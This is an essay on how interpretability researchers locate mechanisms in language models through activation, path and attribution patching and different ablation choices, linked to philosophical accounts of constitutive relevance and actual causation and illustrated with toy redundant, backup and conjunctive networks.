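The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In the backup network, A has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0, so its indirect effect is −1. Some writers instead measure the indirect effect with A held at its normal value. With an "or" gate at the output, this method gives 0 rather than −1, and the direct and indirect effects no longer add up to the total because the two routes interact.

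Mueller and others call the result of patching a component an indirect effect, because they treat the change of prompt as the cause, and the component lies on some of the many routes by which that change reaches the output. The prompt's indirect effect through A, in their terms, is the same number as A's total effect in the formulas above.

Direct logit attribution is the measure of direct effect described earlier that requires no intervention. It multiplies a head's output by the difference between two columns of the unembedding matrix. In the backup network, where A and B can write straight to the output, it correctly assigns 1 to A and 0 to B. For the duplicates and the conjunctive pair, it assigns 0 to both parts, because they write to a later function that computes Y, and it attributes the whole effect to that function. Researchers also apply the unembedding to the whole residual stream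 partway through the model to see what the model would predict there. Li and Janson point out that this is the same as zero-ablating every later layer, so it has the drawbacks of zero ablation.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to isolate a single route by which one head (the sender) affects another component (the receiver). They ran the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted activation, froze all the other heads at their clean values, and recorded the receiver's resulting activation. They then ran the clean prompt again, replacing only the receiver's activation with the recorded one, and measured the logit difference. When the receiver is the final residual stream, this gives the sender's direct effect on the logits.

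"Direct" is slightly inaccurate here, because Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute. The measured effect may therefore pass through MLPs, though not through any other head. An MLP that compensates for the sender will reduce the effect, and an MLP that saturates can still hide a duplicate.

Path patching also distinguishes two arrangements that look identical when researchers patch whole components. A may affect the output only through B, or it may have a direct path to the output while B reads A and boosts or dampens the result. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turned the technique into a general way of stating and testing claims about where a behaviour is located. The technique is hard to scale because the number of complete paths from input to output grows exponentially with the number of layers.

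### Attribution patching

Even patching one component at a time gets expensive. A prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from DeepMind, involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, and each needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the noising estimate as

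$$\hat{I} = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}$$

which is the size of the change multiplied by how steeply the output responds to a very small change. This is exact when the output is a straight-line function of the activation.

The gradient estimate goes wrong where the function is flat. In the duplicates network, Y stays at 1 whenever A + B is above 1. The clean run has A + B = 2, so the gradient is 0 for both parts. In a real network, where the curve levels off gradually, the gradient would be close to 0. Exact noising also gives 0 for each duplicate, so the estimate is correct for each part separately. But noising both together lowers Y by 1, while the two estimates add up to 0.

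A single component can also saturate the function by itself. If one component wrote a 2 to the stream, removing it would lower Y from 1 to 0, but the gradient would still be 0. Kramár and colleagues found errors of this kind in attention heads, whose attention weights barely respond to small changes when they are close to 0 or 1. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after.

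They also found components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled, so that a small error in either could make the estimate far too small. To deal with this, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time, which amounts to freezing that layer at its clean values, and averaged the sizes of the resulting estimates. In the backup network, this would give A a score above 0, because freezing B stops it from cancelling A's direct effect. However, Kramár and colleagues then check the highest-scoring components with exact patching, which would discard A as a false alarm.

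*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) finds that most of the error comes from omitting the term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. This curvature depends on the whole downstream network. In three model families it was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting for the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

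Zhang and Wang can compute the missing term with one extra backward pass. They divide its size by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score, which they use to find the components that need correcting. Applying the correction in five small steps cut the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. This would detect the component that writes a 2, because some of the steps fall where the function is steep. It would not help with duplicates, because a better approximation only gets closer to the exact patching result, which is 0 for one duplicate. The correction leaves out the terms that couple two components, since calculating them for every pair would take too much compute.

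Integrated gradients averages the gradient over points between the corrupted and clean inputs. If A and B rise together across those points, each gets a score of 0.5, whether they are duplicates or conjunctive parts. The method therefore finds both components but doesn't show whether they are redundant or act jointly.

### How much the results depend on the method

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of two ways to corrupt a prompt: swapping key words for similar ones and adding random noise to the embeddings of those words. An influential 2022 study by Meng and colleagues had used noise to place factual recall in the early-middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but with swapped words the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

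Noise seems to disrupt the model as well as remove information. On clean Mary-and-John prompts, the heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, on average. Swapping the names reversed their roles but preserved this pattern, while noise split the attention almost evenly between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda did not conclude that the results from noise were false. On some arithmetic tasks, word swaps produced a sharper peak than noise did.

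The results also depended on which words were corrupted. Corrupting only the second mention of the repeated name revealed at most one of the three copying heads, while corrupting both its first mention and the other name revealed all three with almost every technique. The choice of metric could also make a component easy to miss. Head 11.10 reduces the model's preference for the right answer, but the probability of that answer in the corrupted run was only 0.03. Since a probability cannot fall below 0, patching in the head could lower it by at most 0.03, too little for the head to stand out. The head did stand out when the metric was the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

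The following year, Li and Janson measured how much of the damage from ablation might be spoofing. For the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small on this task, optimal ablation caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. They think spoofing accounts for most of what the older methods measured. They are probably right about the excess over optimal ablation, because the optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than the other values do. But a small remaining loss doesn't mean that a component is idle, as the conjunctive toy example shows.

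Miller and colleagues studied the faithfulness of whole circuits, which is the share of the model's logit difference that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% for their Mary-and-John circuit, using mean ablation of heads at specific token positions. Ablating individual connections instead of heads raised the median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right name was larger than the full model's. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower with ablation at every position than at specific ones. Computing the mean from more prompts raised the scores.

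The average also hid large differences between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging the per-prompt percentages gave a much higher figure than computing one percentage from the averaged logit differences. The extreme scores probably come from prompts where the full model's logit difference, which is the denominator of the percentage, is close to zero.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, a circuit must compute that the next word is a name, while mean ablation already supplies that information. This explains well why zero and mean ablation disagree, but it doesn't justify using a score that depends on the order of averaging, which looks like a clear weakness of the metric.

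More recent work suggests that broad findings about circuits depend less on the choice of method than the specific components identified do. Li and Subramani's 2026 comparison of circuits across six tasks used zero ablation, and repeating it with mean ablation led to the same conclusions. Their two gradient-based scoring methods also produced the same broad pattern. But the two methods' scores for the same example had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36, and of the neurons that appeared in either method's circuit for a given task, 16% appeared in both.

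## When a part belongs to a mechanism

Even if every ablation method gave the same numbers, researchers would still need a rule for deciding which effects make a component part of a mechanism. A large effect isn't enough, since a mouse can't navigate a maze after its heart stops, yet nobody counts the heart as part of the navigation mechanism. Activity during the task isn't enough either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that blood flow increases while people perform cognitive tasks, but that this doesn't make the increase part of the explanation of how they perform them.

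Craver called the relation between a mechanism and its working parts constitutive relevance. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) explains it with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something taps its head. The tap causes the response. The firing of ALML, a touch-sensitive neuron, is constitutively relevant to the response because it is one of the steps that make up the response.

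### Mutual manipulability

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test for this relation, known as mutual manipulability. A part is relevant to a system's behaviour if some change to the part's activity changes the behaviour, and some change to the behaviour changes the part's activity. Both changes must be ideal interventions, a notion from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention on one thing with respect to a second affects the second only through the first.

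*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) illustrates the test with the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in those cells drops, and the tissue collapses. A drug that blocks potassium channels changes how the plant moves, and touching the plant changes what the potassium does. The release of potassium therefore seems to pass the test in both directions.

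Let $U$ mean that changing the part changes the whole, $D$ that changing the whole changes the part, and $R$ that the part is relevant. Craver's proposal has two halves:

$$U \land D \Rightarrow R \qquad\qquad \lnot U \land \lnot D \Rightarrow \lnot R$$

When only one of $U$ and $D$ holds, Craver says that relevance is indeterminate. Baumgartner and Gebharter read the test as both necessary and sufficient. That would require a stronger second half, $\lnot(U \land D) \Rightarrow \lnot R$, which excludes any part that fails in even one direction. Craver and colleagues reply that the 2007 book repeatedly calls the test sufficient and gives counterexamples to its being necessary. They seem to be right about the text. The difference matters for redundant parts, because the stronger reading excludes a part whose removal changes nothing, while Craver's own reading leaves open whether that part belongs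 to the mechanism.

In *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, Povich and Craver describe two kinds of parts that belong to a mechanism but fail the test. The walls around an engine's pistons do not change while the engine runs, so changing the engine's behaviour does not change them. Redundant parts fail in the other direction, because an experimenter can alter one without affecting the whole.

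### Recording, ablation and stimulation

Craver based the test on experiments neuroscientists already used. *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver, 2002) sorts them into three kinds, each with a close counterpart in work on language models.

| Experiment | In memory research | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Put a rat in a maze and record from its hippocampus | Run a prompt and cache a head's activation |
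| Interference | Delete a receptor gene and test the animal's memory | Ablate a head and measure the logit difference |
| Stimulation | Increase a receptor's activity and test memory | Copy a head's clean activation into a corrupted run |

In the early 1970s, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found cells in the rat hippocampus that fired only when the rat was in a particular place, facing a particular way. This suggests that the hippocampus holds a map, though Craver notes that something else could cause both the firing and the successful navigation. Cached activations have the same weakness as evidence, since an attention head may respond to the names in a sentence without affecting which name the model predicts.

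Interference experiments address this. In 1996, several groups reported on mice that lacked a gene for the NMDA receptor in one region of the hippocampus. Normal mice soon learned to swim straight to a hidden platform in a pool, while the altered mice swam about at random. The altered mice's map-like cells responded to larger, less sharply defined areas, and the affected synapses no longer grew stronger with use under normal conditions. Craver worries that deleting a gene damages cells and that this damage may alter the organisation of the hippocampus or the rest of the brain, which could itself cause a memory deficit. Ablation in a network has a comparable problem called spoofing, in which the inserted value gives later layers wrong information.

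A stimulation experiment in 1999 helped address the worry that an intervention affects memory only by causing accidental damage. Researchers engineered adult mice to produce more NMDA receptors of a type that is normally common in young mice. The altered mice learned faster than ordinary adults and remembered for longer, which accidental damage is unlikely to explain.

Craver's 2002 examples all produced visible effects. The toy networks show what happens when one of the experiments has no visible effect. Suppose an input signal turns the parts on as before, and the backup B responds only if A is off. An experimenter can then change the behaviour of the whole by turning on the signal, and record each part to see whether it changes too.

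With recording and ablation as the only experiments, the conjunctive and additive parts pass in both directions, but the duplicates pass in only one. Both duplicates turn on with the signal, so $D$ holds, but ablating either one leaves Y at 1. Single ablation therefore leaves them unclassified. Part A of the backup network gets the same result. Part B fails in both directions because it stays off when the signal comes on and ablating it changes nothing. A researcher who took those two null results as final would class B as irrelevant, along with parts that have no connection to Y.

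That would be premature even by the terms of the test. Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that to show that a part is irrelevant, one must show that no suitable intervention is possible, and an ablation is only one possible intervention. Forcing B on while the signal is off turns Y on. Forcing a duplicate on does the same, and Craver's wording allows stimulation as well as inhibition, so a duplicate might pass the 2007 test. Whether it does depends largely on Craver's proviso that the changes occur in the conditions relevant to the explanation. If a researcher wants to know how the network responds to a signal, an experiment with no signal may not qualify.

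### Intervening on a whole

Baumgartner and Gebharter raised a more basic objection, which is that the top-down half of the test calls for an intervention that cannot exist. An ideal intervention on the whole must affect a part only through the whole. But the behaviour of a whole cannot change unless something about its parts changes, so any intervention on the whole also changes at least one part directly.

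They consider three ways to draw the causal arrows. In the first two, the intervention changes either the whole, which then changes the part, or the part, which then changes the whole. Most mechanists reject both because they hold that causes and effects must not overlap, and a part overlaps with its whole. For example, speaking a sentence does not cause its first half. In the third, the intervention changes the part and the whole at once, so it isn't an ideal intervention.

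If the test is a necessary condition, as on their reading, nothing is ever constitutively relevant to anything. If it is a sufficient condition, as on Craver's reading, the problem is smaller but still serious, because nothing can meet the condition and so the test never establishes that a part is relevant. Bert Leuridan instead argued that constitutive relevance is a form of causation that runs in both directions.

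In a forward pass, for example, the whole might be the process that leads from the sentence about Mary and John to the logits. Nobody can alter that process without changing at least one activation. Researchers instead change the prompt, which is an ordinary cause of everything that follows.

Craver and colleagues give essentially this reply. They describe a mechanism as a process that leads from an input to an output, and treat a top-down experiment as an intervention on the input. The tap on the worm's head comes before the neuron fires, so no whole has to act on its own part. Harinen's *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2018) had already moved toward this view. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* made a related repair by dividing the phenomenon into temporal parts.

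### Matched experiments and causal betweenness

Craver and colleagues replaced the 2007 test with one that they call matched interlevel experiments. A component is relevant if it meets four conditions:

1. Inhibiting the component while the input is present alters or prevents the output.
2. Stimulating the component produces the output.
3. When the input is present and the output follows, the component is active.
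4. The activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity recorded in the third.

The last condition rules out a mistake that the first three allow. Suppose a neuron fires in oscillating bursts when the worm backs up, and an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. Both are called "activation", but the experiments concern different activities. The amount of stimulation matters too. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster but never kills it, although extreme stimulation can.

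Activation patching suits this requirement because denoising inserts a value that the component takes in a clean run, so the stimulation automatically matches the recording. An experimenter who inserts zeros or multiplies an activation by 20 may be studying values that never occur in normal use.

The table shows what the three experiments find in the toy networks. Stimulation means turning the part on while the signal is off.

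| Part | Ablate, signal on | Stimulate, signal off | Record, signal on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either duplicate | Y stays at 1 | Y rises to 1 | On |
| Backup network, A | Y stays at 1 | Y rises to 1 | On |
| Backup network, B | Y stays at 1 | Y rises to 1 | Off |
| Either conjunctive part | Y falls to 0 | Y stays at 0 | On |
| Either additive part | Y falls from 2 to 1 | Y rises to 1 | On |

Only the additive parts meet all three conditions (if we count a partial rise in Y as producing the output). The revised test is stricter than the old one because it requires both inhibition and stimulation to affect the output. Redundant parts fail under inhibition, and conjunctive parts, which passed the old test, fail under stimulation. The idle backup also fails the matching condition, since it is never on in a normal run. Craver and colleagues offer the test only as a sufficient condition, so parts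 that fail it are left unclassified. It is still awkward that the additive network passes, since it is an aggregate and hardly a mechanism.

The other parts also pass the experiments if we first set their partner. Duplicate A passes all of them when B is held off, and conjunctive A does when B is held on. When A is held off, the backup B comes on with the signal, removing B stops Y, and stimulating B produces Y. Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause relies on a similar step. But a researcher has to know which partner to set, and for the backup, it is unclear whether we can learn from an experiment on a network without A what belongs to the mechanism in a network with A.

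Craver and colleagues separate the test from the relation that it detects. The relation, they argue, is causal betweenness. A component is constitutively relevant if it lies on a causal path from the mechanism's input to its output. Hans Reichenbach had defined betweenness in terms of probability in 1956. Roughly, B lies between A and C if

$$P(C \mid B) > P(C \mid A) \quad \text{and} \quad P(C \mid A, B) = P(C \mid B)$$

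Salmon objected that a step in a causal chain can make the outcome less likely, as when a ball bounces off the referee's head into the goal. Craver and colleagues therefore require a continuous process, in which the input helps produce the component's activity and that activity helps produce the output.

Both duplicates seem to meet this requirement, because each is on and contributes to the sum from which the next function computes Y. The idle backup contributes nothing in a normal run, so it is not between the input and the output. However, the meaning of "produce" is not entirely clear. Craver and colleagues leave the notion open and admit that prevention and inhibition have long been a problem for theories of production. Transformers add another difficulty, because a head always outputs some vector, and researchers have not agreed on what value counts as idle.

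Standing conditions are another limit of the test. Craver and colleagues describe the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns. Without the bracket, pedalling does not move the bicycle, but nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and it does not change when someone pedals. Miller and colleagues studied a connection that carries token positions, which resembles the bracket because recordings of it show no change between inputs.

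*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) disputes the claim that the revision keeps the spirit of the original without its confusion. The objection is understandable, because mutual manipulability was supposed to describe a non-causal relation between part and whole, whereas betweenness is defined by causes. Betweenness may also admit too many components. In a transformer, nearly every component responds somewhat to the prompt and has some effect on the logits, so nearly every component lies between them. A researcher needs a threshold to get a useful circuit, and the concept of betweenness doesn't supply one.

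### Inferring parts from their coupling with the whole

An intervention is fat-handed if it changes several variables that the experimenter wanted to change separately. Baumgartner and Gebharter treat this obstacle as evidence of constitution. They argue that if every available intervention on the whole is fat-handed in that it also changes some parts, and the whole and those parts are mutually manipulable in a suitably weakened sense, the best explanation is that those parts constitute the whole. In *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), Baumgartner and Casini developed this into a theory that constitution explains why nobody can uncouple a phenomenon from its constituents. Such an inference is abductive, meaning that it picks the best available explanation and can be wrong.

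The coupling is easy to see in the duplicates network. If we leave the gate that reads A and B unchanged, we can bring Y from 1 to 0 only by turning off both parts. Stopping Y therefore changes both A and B, so both look like constituents, even though ablating either one alone had no effect. In the backup network, stopping Y means turning off A and keeping B off. B's value never changes, and its connection with Y shows only in runs where A has already failed.

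Whether B belongs to the mechanism depends on whether those runs count. Baumgartner and Gebharter exclude a part from a mechanism if it makes no difference to the mechanism's behaviour under any circumstances. B, the idle backup, is not excluded, because it makes a difference when A is off. That is not yet a reason to include B, but it does distinguish B from a part with no connection to Y, which ablation could not do.

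An advantage of the abductive approach is that it doesn't rely on a single experiment to settle whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Its practical drawback is that a researcher would have to search through many interventions, including joint ones, to know that none stops Y without changing A. Kistler (2025) proposes instead that researchers build a separate model for each level from the interventions and measurements available there, then merge the models using what they know about space and time.

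### Minimal sufficient sets

The philosophers Mark Couch and Jens Harbecke start from regularities instead of interventions, drawing on John Mackie's work on causes. A short circuit can start a fire, but only if there is also something to burn, and other fires start without a short circuit. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In Povich and Craver's summary of Couch's version, a component is an insufficient but non-redundant member of a set of contributors that is sufficient, though not necessary, for the behaviour of the whole. Harbecke defends a regularity theory of constitution and a Boolean method for inferring constitution from data.

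A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. If sets did not have to be minimal, every part of a network would count as part of the mechanism, because the complete network is sufficient for everything it does. In the duplicates network, the gate and A form one minimal sufficient set, and the gate and B form another. The gate, A and B together are sufficient but not minimal. A and B are both parts of the mechanism because each belongs to a minimal sufficient set.

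The criterion admits redundant parts because the word "non-redundant" applies within a set. Taking A away from the gate leaves a set that no longer produces Y, so A qualifies even though a different set would produce Y. If a language model has several minimal sets, they amount to several circuits for one task.

The conjunctive network has a single minimal set, which contains the gate and both parts. In the additive network, the minimal set depends on the phenomenon we want to explain. It includes both A and B if we want to explain why Y equals 2, but A and B are alternatives if we only want to explain why Y is above 0, because either is enough.

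In the backup network, whether B is part of the mechanism depends on which parts a set can contain. If a set can contain any intact part, active or not, then A and B each belong to a minimal set, because with the signal on, either is enough to produce Y when the other is missing. The idle backup, B, is then part of the mechanism. If a set can contain only parts that are active in the run under study, B is never in one, and only A is part of the mechanism.

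Regularity accounts usually concern types of event and what holds across many occasions, which favours the broader answer. Craver and colleagues developed the betweenness account for single occasions, so some of the disagreement about B comes from asking about different things. Some disagreement would remain, because if A never failed on any input, B would never turn on outside an experiment, and researchers would still have to decide whether to list it.

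| Part | 2007 test with ablation and recording | Matched experiments | Causal betweenness | Minimal sets of intact parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either duplicate | Unclassified | Unclassified | Part | Part |
| Backup network, A | Unclassified | Unclassified | Part | Part |
| Backup network, B | Irrelevant, if the null results are final | Unclassified | Not a part of the normal run | Part |
| Either conjunctive part | Part | Unclassified | Part | Part |
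| Either additive part | Part | Part | Part | Part, if Y = 2 is to be explained |

Minimal sufficiency is the most useful of these criteria for finding redundant parts, but it also requires the most data. In natural runs of the duplicates network, A and B are either both on or both off, which is compatible with A alone producing the output, B alone producing it, or either being enough. Distinguishing these possibilities requires runs with one part on and the other off. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small can be intact or ablated in $2^{144}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. The criterion defines what to look for, but researchers need another method to narrow the search.

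### Gene knockouts and degeneracy

Biologists faced the same problem long before researchers began ablating attention heads. Craver and colleagues use the example of the kidneys. Each kidney can regulate blood concentration without the other, though normally both do. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and a test of blood concentration will probably show no effect unless the experimenter puts the system under heavy strain.

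Strain is also a useful idea for networks. Ablating either duplicate alone has no effect because the gate needs a total of only 1, and each duplicate supplies 1. If a harder input raised the requirement to 2, the duplicates would become a conjunctive pair, and single ablation would find both. Testing a circuit only on easy prompts may therefore miss components that the model needs on difficult ones.

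In 1998, Daniel Garry and colleagues reported that mice whose myoglobin gene had been knocked out exercised normally, even though the protein stores oxygen in muscle and had seemed essential for sustained effort. A year later, Axel Gödecke and colleagues found part of the reason. Mice without myoglobin had more capillaries in the heart, greater blood flow through it, and a higher proportion of red cells in their blood. Myoglobin did have a function, but the mice had developed other ways to get oxygen where it was needed.

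Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that such cases are common in biology and that "redundancy" is often the wrong word for them. They used "redundancy" for identical elements that do the same job, and "degeneracy" for structurally different elements that can do the same job. The mice are an example of degeneracy because capillaries are structurally different from myoglobin. Two attention heads with different weight matrices that both promote "Mary" would be another example.

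Degenerate elements, unlike identical copies, can do the same thing in one context and different things in another. A researcher who cannot distinguish two heads on the Mary-and-John prompts may therefore be able to find other prompts on which only one of them is active.

Craver and colleagues accept that their experiments will often miss redundant components, and they recommend other evidence, such as correlations, the timing of events, and structure. They also find the INUS approach promising for redundant mechanisms, but say nobody has yet worked out how to combine it with their own account. Structural evidence is unusually easy to get in a neural network. A researcher can tell from a head's weights which tokens it would promote, whether or not ablating it changes the output.

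Sandra Mitchell raised a deeper difficulty in 2008. Woodward's theory of causal explanation relies on modularity, the assumption that an experimenter can disrupt one causal relation without changing the others. A knockout that prompts the rest of an organism to reorganise seems to violate this assumption. The hearts and blood of the mice without myoglobin had also changed, so these mice differed from ordinary mice by more than the missing protein.

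In a trained network with fixed weights, ablating one component does not change the rules that the others follow. When a researcher ablates A in the backup network, B turns on because its input has changed, but it follows the same rule as before. This is also true of every component of a transformer during a forward pass. An experimenter can therefore hold B at its recorded value and measure what A was contributing, whereas nobody can hold a mouse's capillaries at the density they would have had without the intervention. This advantage is lost if researchers continue training after removing a component, since the remaining weights can change to compensate.

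## Overdetermination and preemption in theories of causation

Researchers ablate a component to learn what would have happened without it. David Hume suggested in 1748 that a cause is something without which its effect would never have existed. Lawyers call this idea the but-for test, as in "but for the faulty brakes, the accident would not have happened." In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis turned the idea into a theory. An event E counterfactually depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred.

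Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. If the rocks hit at the same moment, the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so the shattering depends on neither throw even though the rocks broke the bottle. This is overdetermination, and the duplicates network has the same structure. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, but the shattering still doesn't depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. The backup network works in much the same way, with A in Suzy's role and B in Billy's.

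Lewis concluded that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. He proposed that C causes E if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. If we add a step D to the backup network, A turns on D, D turns on Y, and B still reads A directly. If we then turn off only D, B stays at 0 because A is still on, and Y falls to 0. So Y depends on D and D depends on A, which means A counts as a cause of Y even though Y doesn't depend on A. In a transformer, a researcher can get the same result without adding a component by blocking only the direct path from A to the output.

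The repair fails if B reads D instead of A, because turning off D then turns on B. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* models the bottle example this way, where Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's doesn't, so removing Suzy's hit makes Billy's rock hit. Chains don't help with duplicates either, because B's side is still enough for Y whichever step we remove on A's side. In 2000 Lewis broadened the theory again so that influencing how or when an event occurs counts as causing it. In a network, any measurable change in Y would then count, which helps with partial redundancy but not with a fully saturated gate.

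### Dependence along a chain

Lewis also assumes that the first event in a chain of dependence causes the last. An example from the philosopher Ned Hall suggests that this isn't always true. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had stayed where it was. Few people would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

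Mueller argues that interpretability research inherits both problems, missed redundant causes and unreliable chains, from the counterfactual theory. A circuit is usually drawn as a graph, but an arrow from A to B and another from B to the output don't guarantee that A matters to the output. Mueller cites the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who showed that the inference is safe if every path from A to the output passes through B and A can produce every value that B can take. The boulder example fails the first requirement because the boulder can also affect the hiker directly, not just by causing the hiker to duck.

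Single neurons and heads will rarely meet Halpern's condition, because information can usually bypass them. The entire residual stream after a layer does form a bottleneck, but it is too large a unit to interpret. Mueller infers that dependence in neural networks will often not be transitive. That is plausible, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a chain that doesn't meet it may still carry dependence from end to end. The rarity of such bottlenecks does support Mueller's more cautious advice to treat each arrow as a claim about only two neighbouring components.

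He uses Pythia-70M, a small language model, to illustrate what is missed when local dependencies are ignored. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit of sparse autoencoder features for continuing a numbered list, where the model predicts "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The circuit included an attention feature in layer 3 (counting from 0) that promotes the next item in a sequence. But nothing in the circuit led into this feature, so the circuit did not show how the model computes it from the text.

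Mueller reran the same search but measured effects on the feature's activation instead of on the logit difference. The new circuit had a chain of features leading up to that feature. Features in layer 0 responded to particular numbers, features in layer 1 to sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 to increasing sequences. A parallel chain began with features that responded to commas and ended with features that responded to comma-separated lists of numbers. The search also found features that responded to numbered citations, which may reflect the choice of texts more than how the model counts.

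This clearly shows that a search aimed at the output can miss the early steps of a computation. It is weaker evidence for broken chains, because the number features may have had an effect on the logit difference that was too small to pass the threshold. Mueller also labelled the features by hand in a single circuit, which he calls an anecdote.

Because of these two problems, he recommends that researchers keep some components that affect only other components, and use varied data so that the graph doesn't fill up with features specific to one kind of text. They should state exactly which units they intervene on. To find redundant causes, they should search over sets of components, perhaps greedily, since nobody can test every combination. They should also force components on as well as ablating them, and keep a component if either experiment changes the behaviour.

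The last suggestion would find every part of the four toy networks, even the idle backup that denoising misses, but it would also produce false positives. Almost any neuron whose output vector points towards "Mary" will raise the logit for "Mary" if a researcher increases its activation enough, whether or not the model ever uses it that way.

Mueller argues against accepting some missed components to keep the search manageable. Models may store certain kinds of information more redundantly than others, he says, and the omissions would then make the picture biased as well as incomplete. He also considers replacing the counterfactual theory with another, such as Wesley Salmon's, in which a cause passes on a conserved quantity. But it isn't obvious what a transformer conserves, and counterfactual experiments are unusually easy to run on a network, so he keeps the counterfactual theory and asks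 researchers to apply it more carefully.

### Actual causes

Halpern and Judea Pearl have spent much of the past 25 years trying to state that theory so that it gives sensible results for Suzy and Billy. They describe a situation with structural equations, each of which computes the value of one variable from the values of others. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant. A forward pass fits this description well, because the prompt and the weights determine every activation, and ablation overwrites one of those activations.

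Their definition has gone through three versions. The latest is in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015). Let $X$ be a set of variables with actual values $x$. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually happen.
2. There is a set $W$ of other variables, with actual values $w$, and an alternative setting $x'$, such that changing $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at $w$ prevents $\varphi$:

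$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\;\lnot\varphi$$

3. No smaller set inside $X$ meets the first two conditions.

If $W$ is empty, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test. The definition also lets us hold any other variables fixed at their actual values.

In the backup network, if we set A to 0 and put B in $W$, B is held at its actual value of 0. This prevents B from compensating for A, so Y falls to 0. A is therefore a cause of Y. This is the same experiment as freezing B to measure A's direct effect. B is not a cause, because its actual value is 0 and raising it to 1 cannot change Y to 0.

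In the duplicates network, setting A to 0 leaves Y at 1, even if B is frozen at its actual value of 1, so A by itself is not a cause. Neither is B. But setting both to 0 turns Y off, and no smaller set does, so the pair is a cause. Halpern calls A and B parts of a cause, and notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one. In the conjunctive network, each component passes the but-for test and is a cause on its own. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same verdicts about a forest fire. Lightning and an arsonist's match are a cause only as a pair if each is enough to start the fire, and each is a cause on its own if they have to combine.

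In the additive network, each part is a cause of Y being 2, but only the pair is a cause of Y being above 0. Under the definition, the boulder is also, sensibly, not a cause of the hiker's survival. Without the boulder, the hiker survives whether they duck anyway or respond to its absence by standing still.

The original definition, from 2001, placed fewer restrictions on $W$ and allowed researchers to set other variables to values they never had. With B switched off, Y depends on A, so A is a cause of Y by itself, and the same is true of B. This fits the intuition that when two rocks hit a bottle simultaneously, each one broke it. But the definition risks counting too many things as causes. With Suzy's throw removed, whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy's throw, so his throw could count as a cause even when his rock arrives late.

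Halpern and Pearl blocked this result by also requiring the effect to survive when we restore other variables to their actual values. Billy's rock actually missed, so if we remove Suzy's throw, keep Billy's, and restore his miss, the bottle stays whole and his throw doesn't count as a cause. Other examples exposed problems with this condition, which led to a stricter version in 2005 and then to the modified definition. Halpern made the last change because people who blame Suzy point to what really happened, so he thinks only actual values should count. He admits that he knows no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and that the best he can do is show that a definition is useful.

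A causal model can rule out Billy as a cause only if it includes a variable for whether his rock hits. Chockler and Halpern show that in a simpler model, which records only who threw, Suzy and Billy are symmetrical and both count as causes. An ablation study that records only which components are intact has the same limitation, so it can't distinguish the backup network from the duplicates. To find out which component produced the output, a researcher also has to record the activations.

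### Sufficient sets and degrees of responsibility

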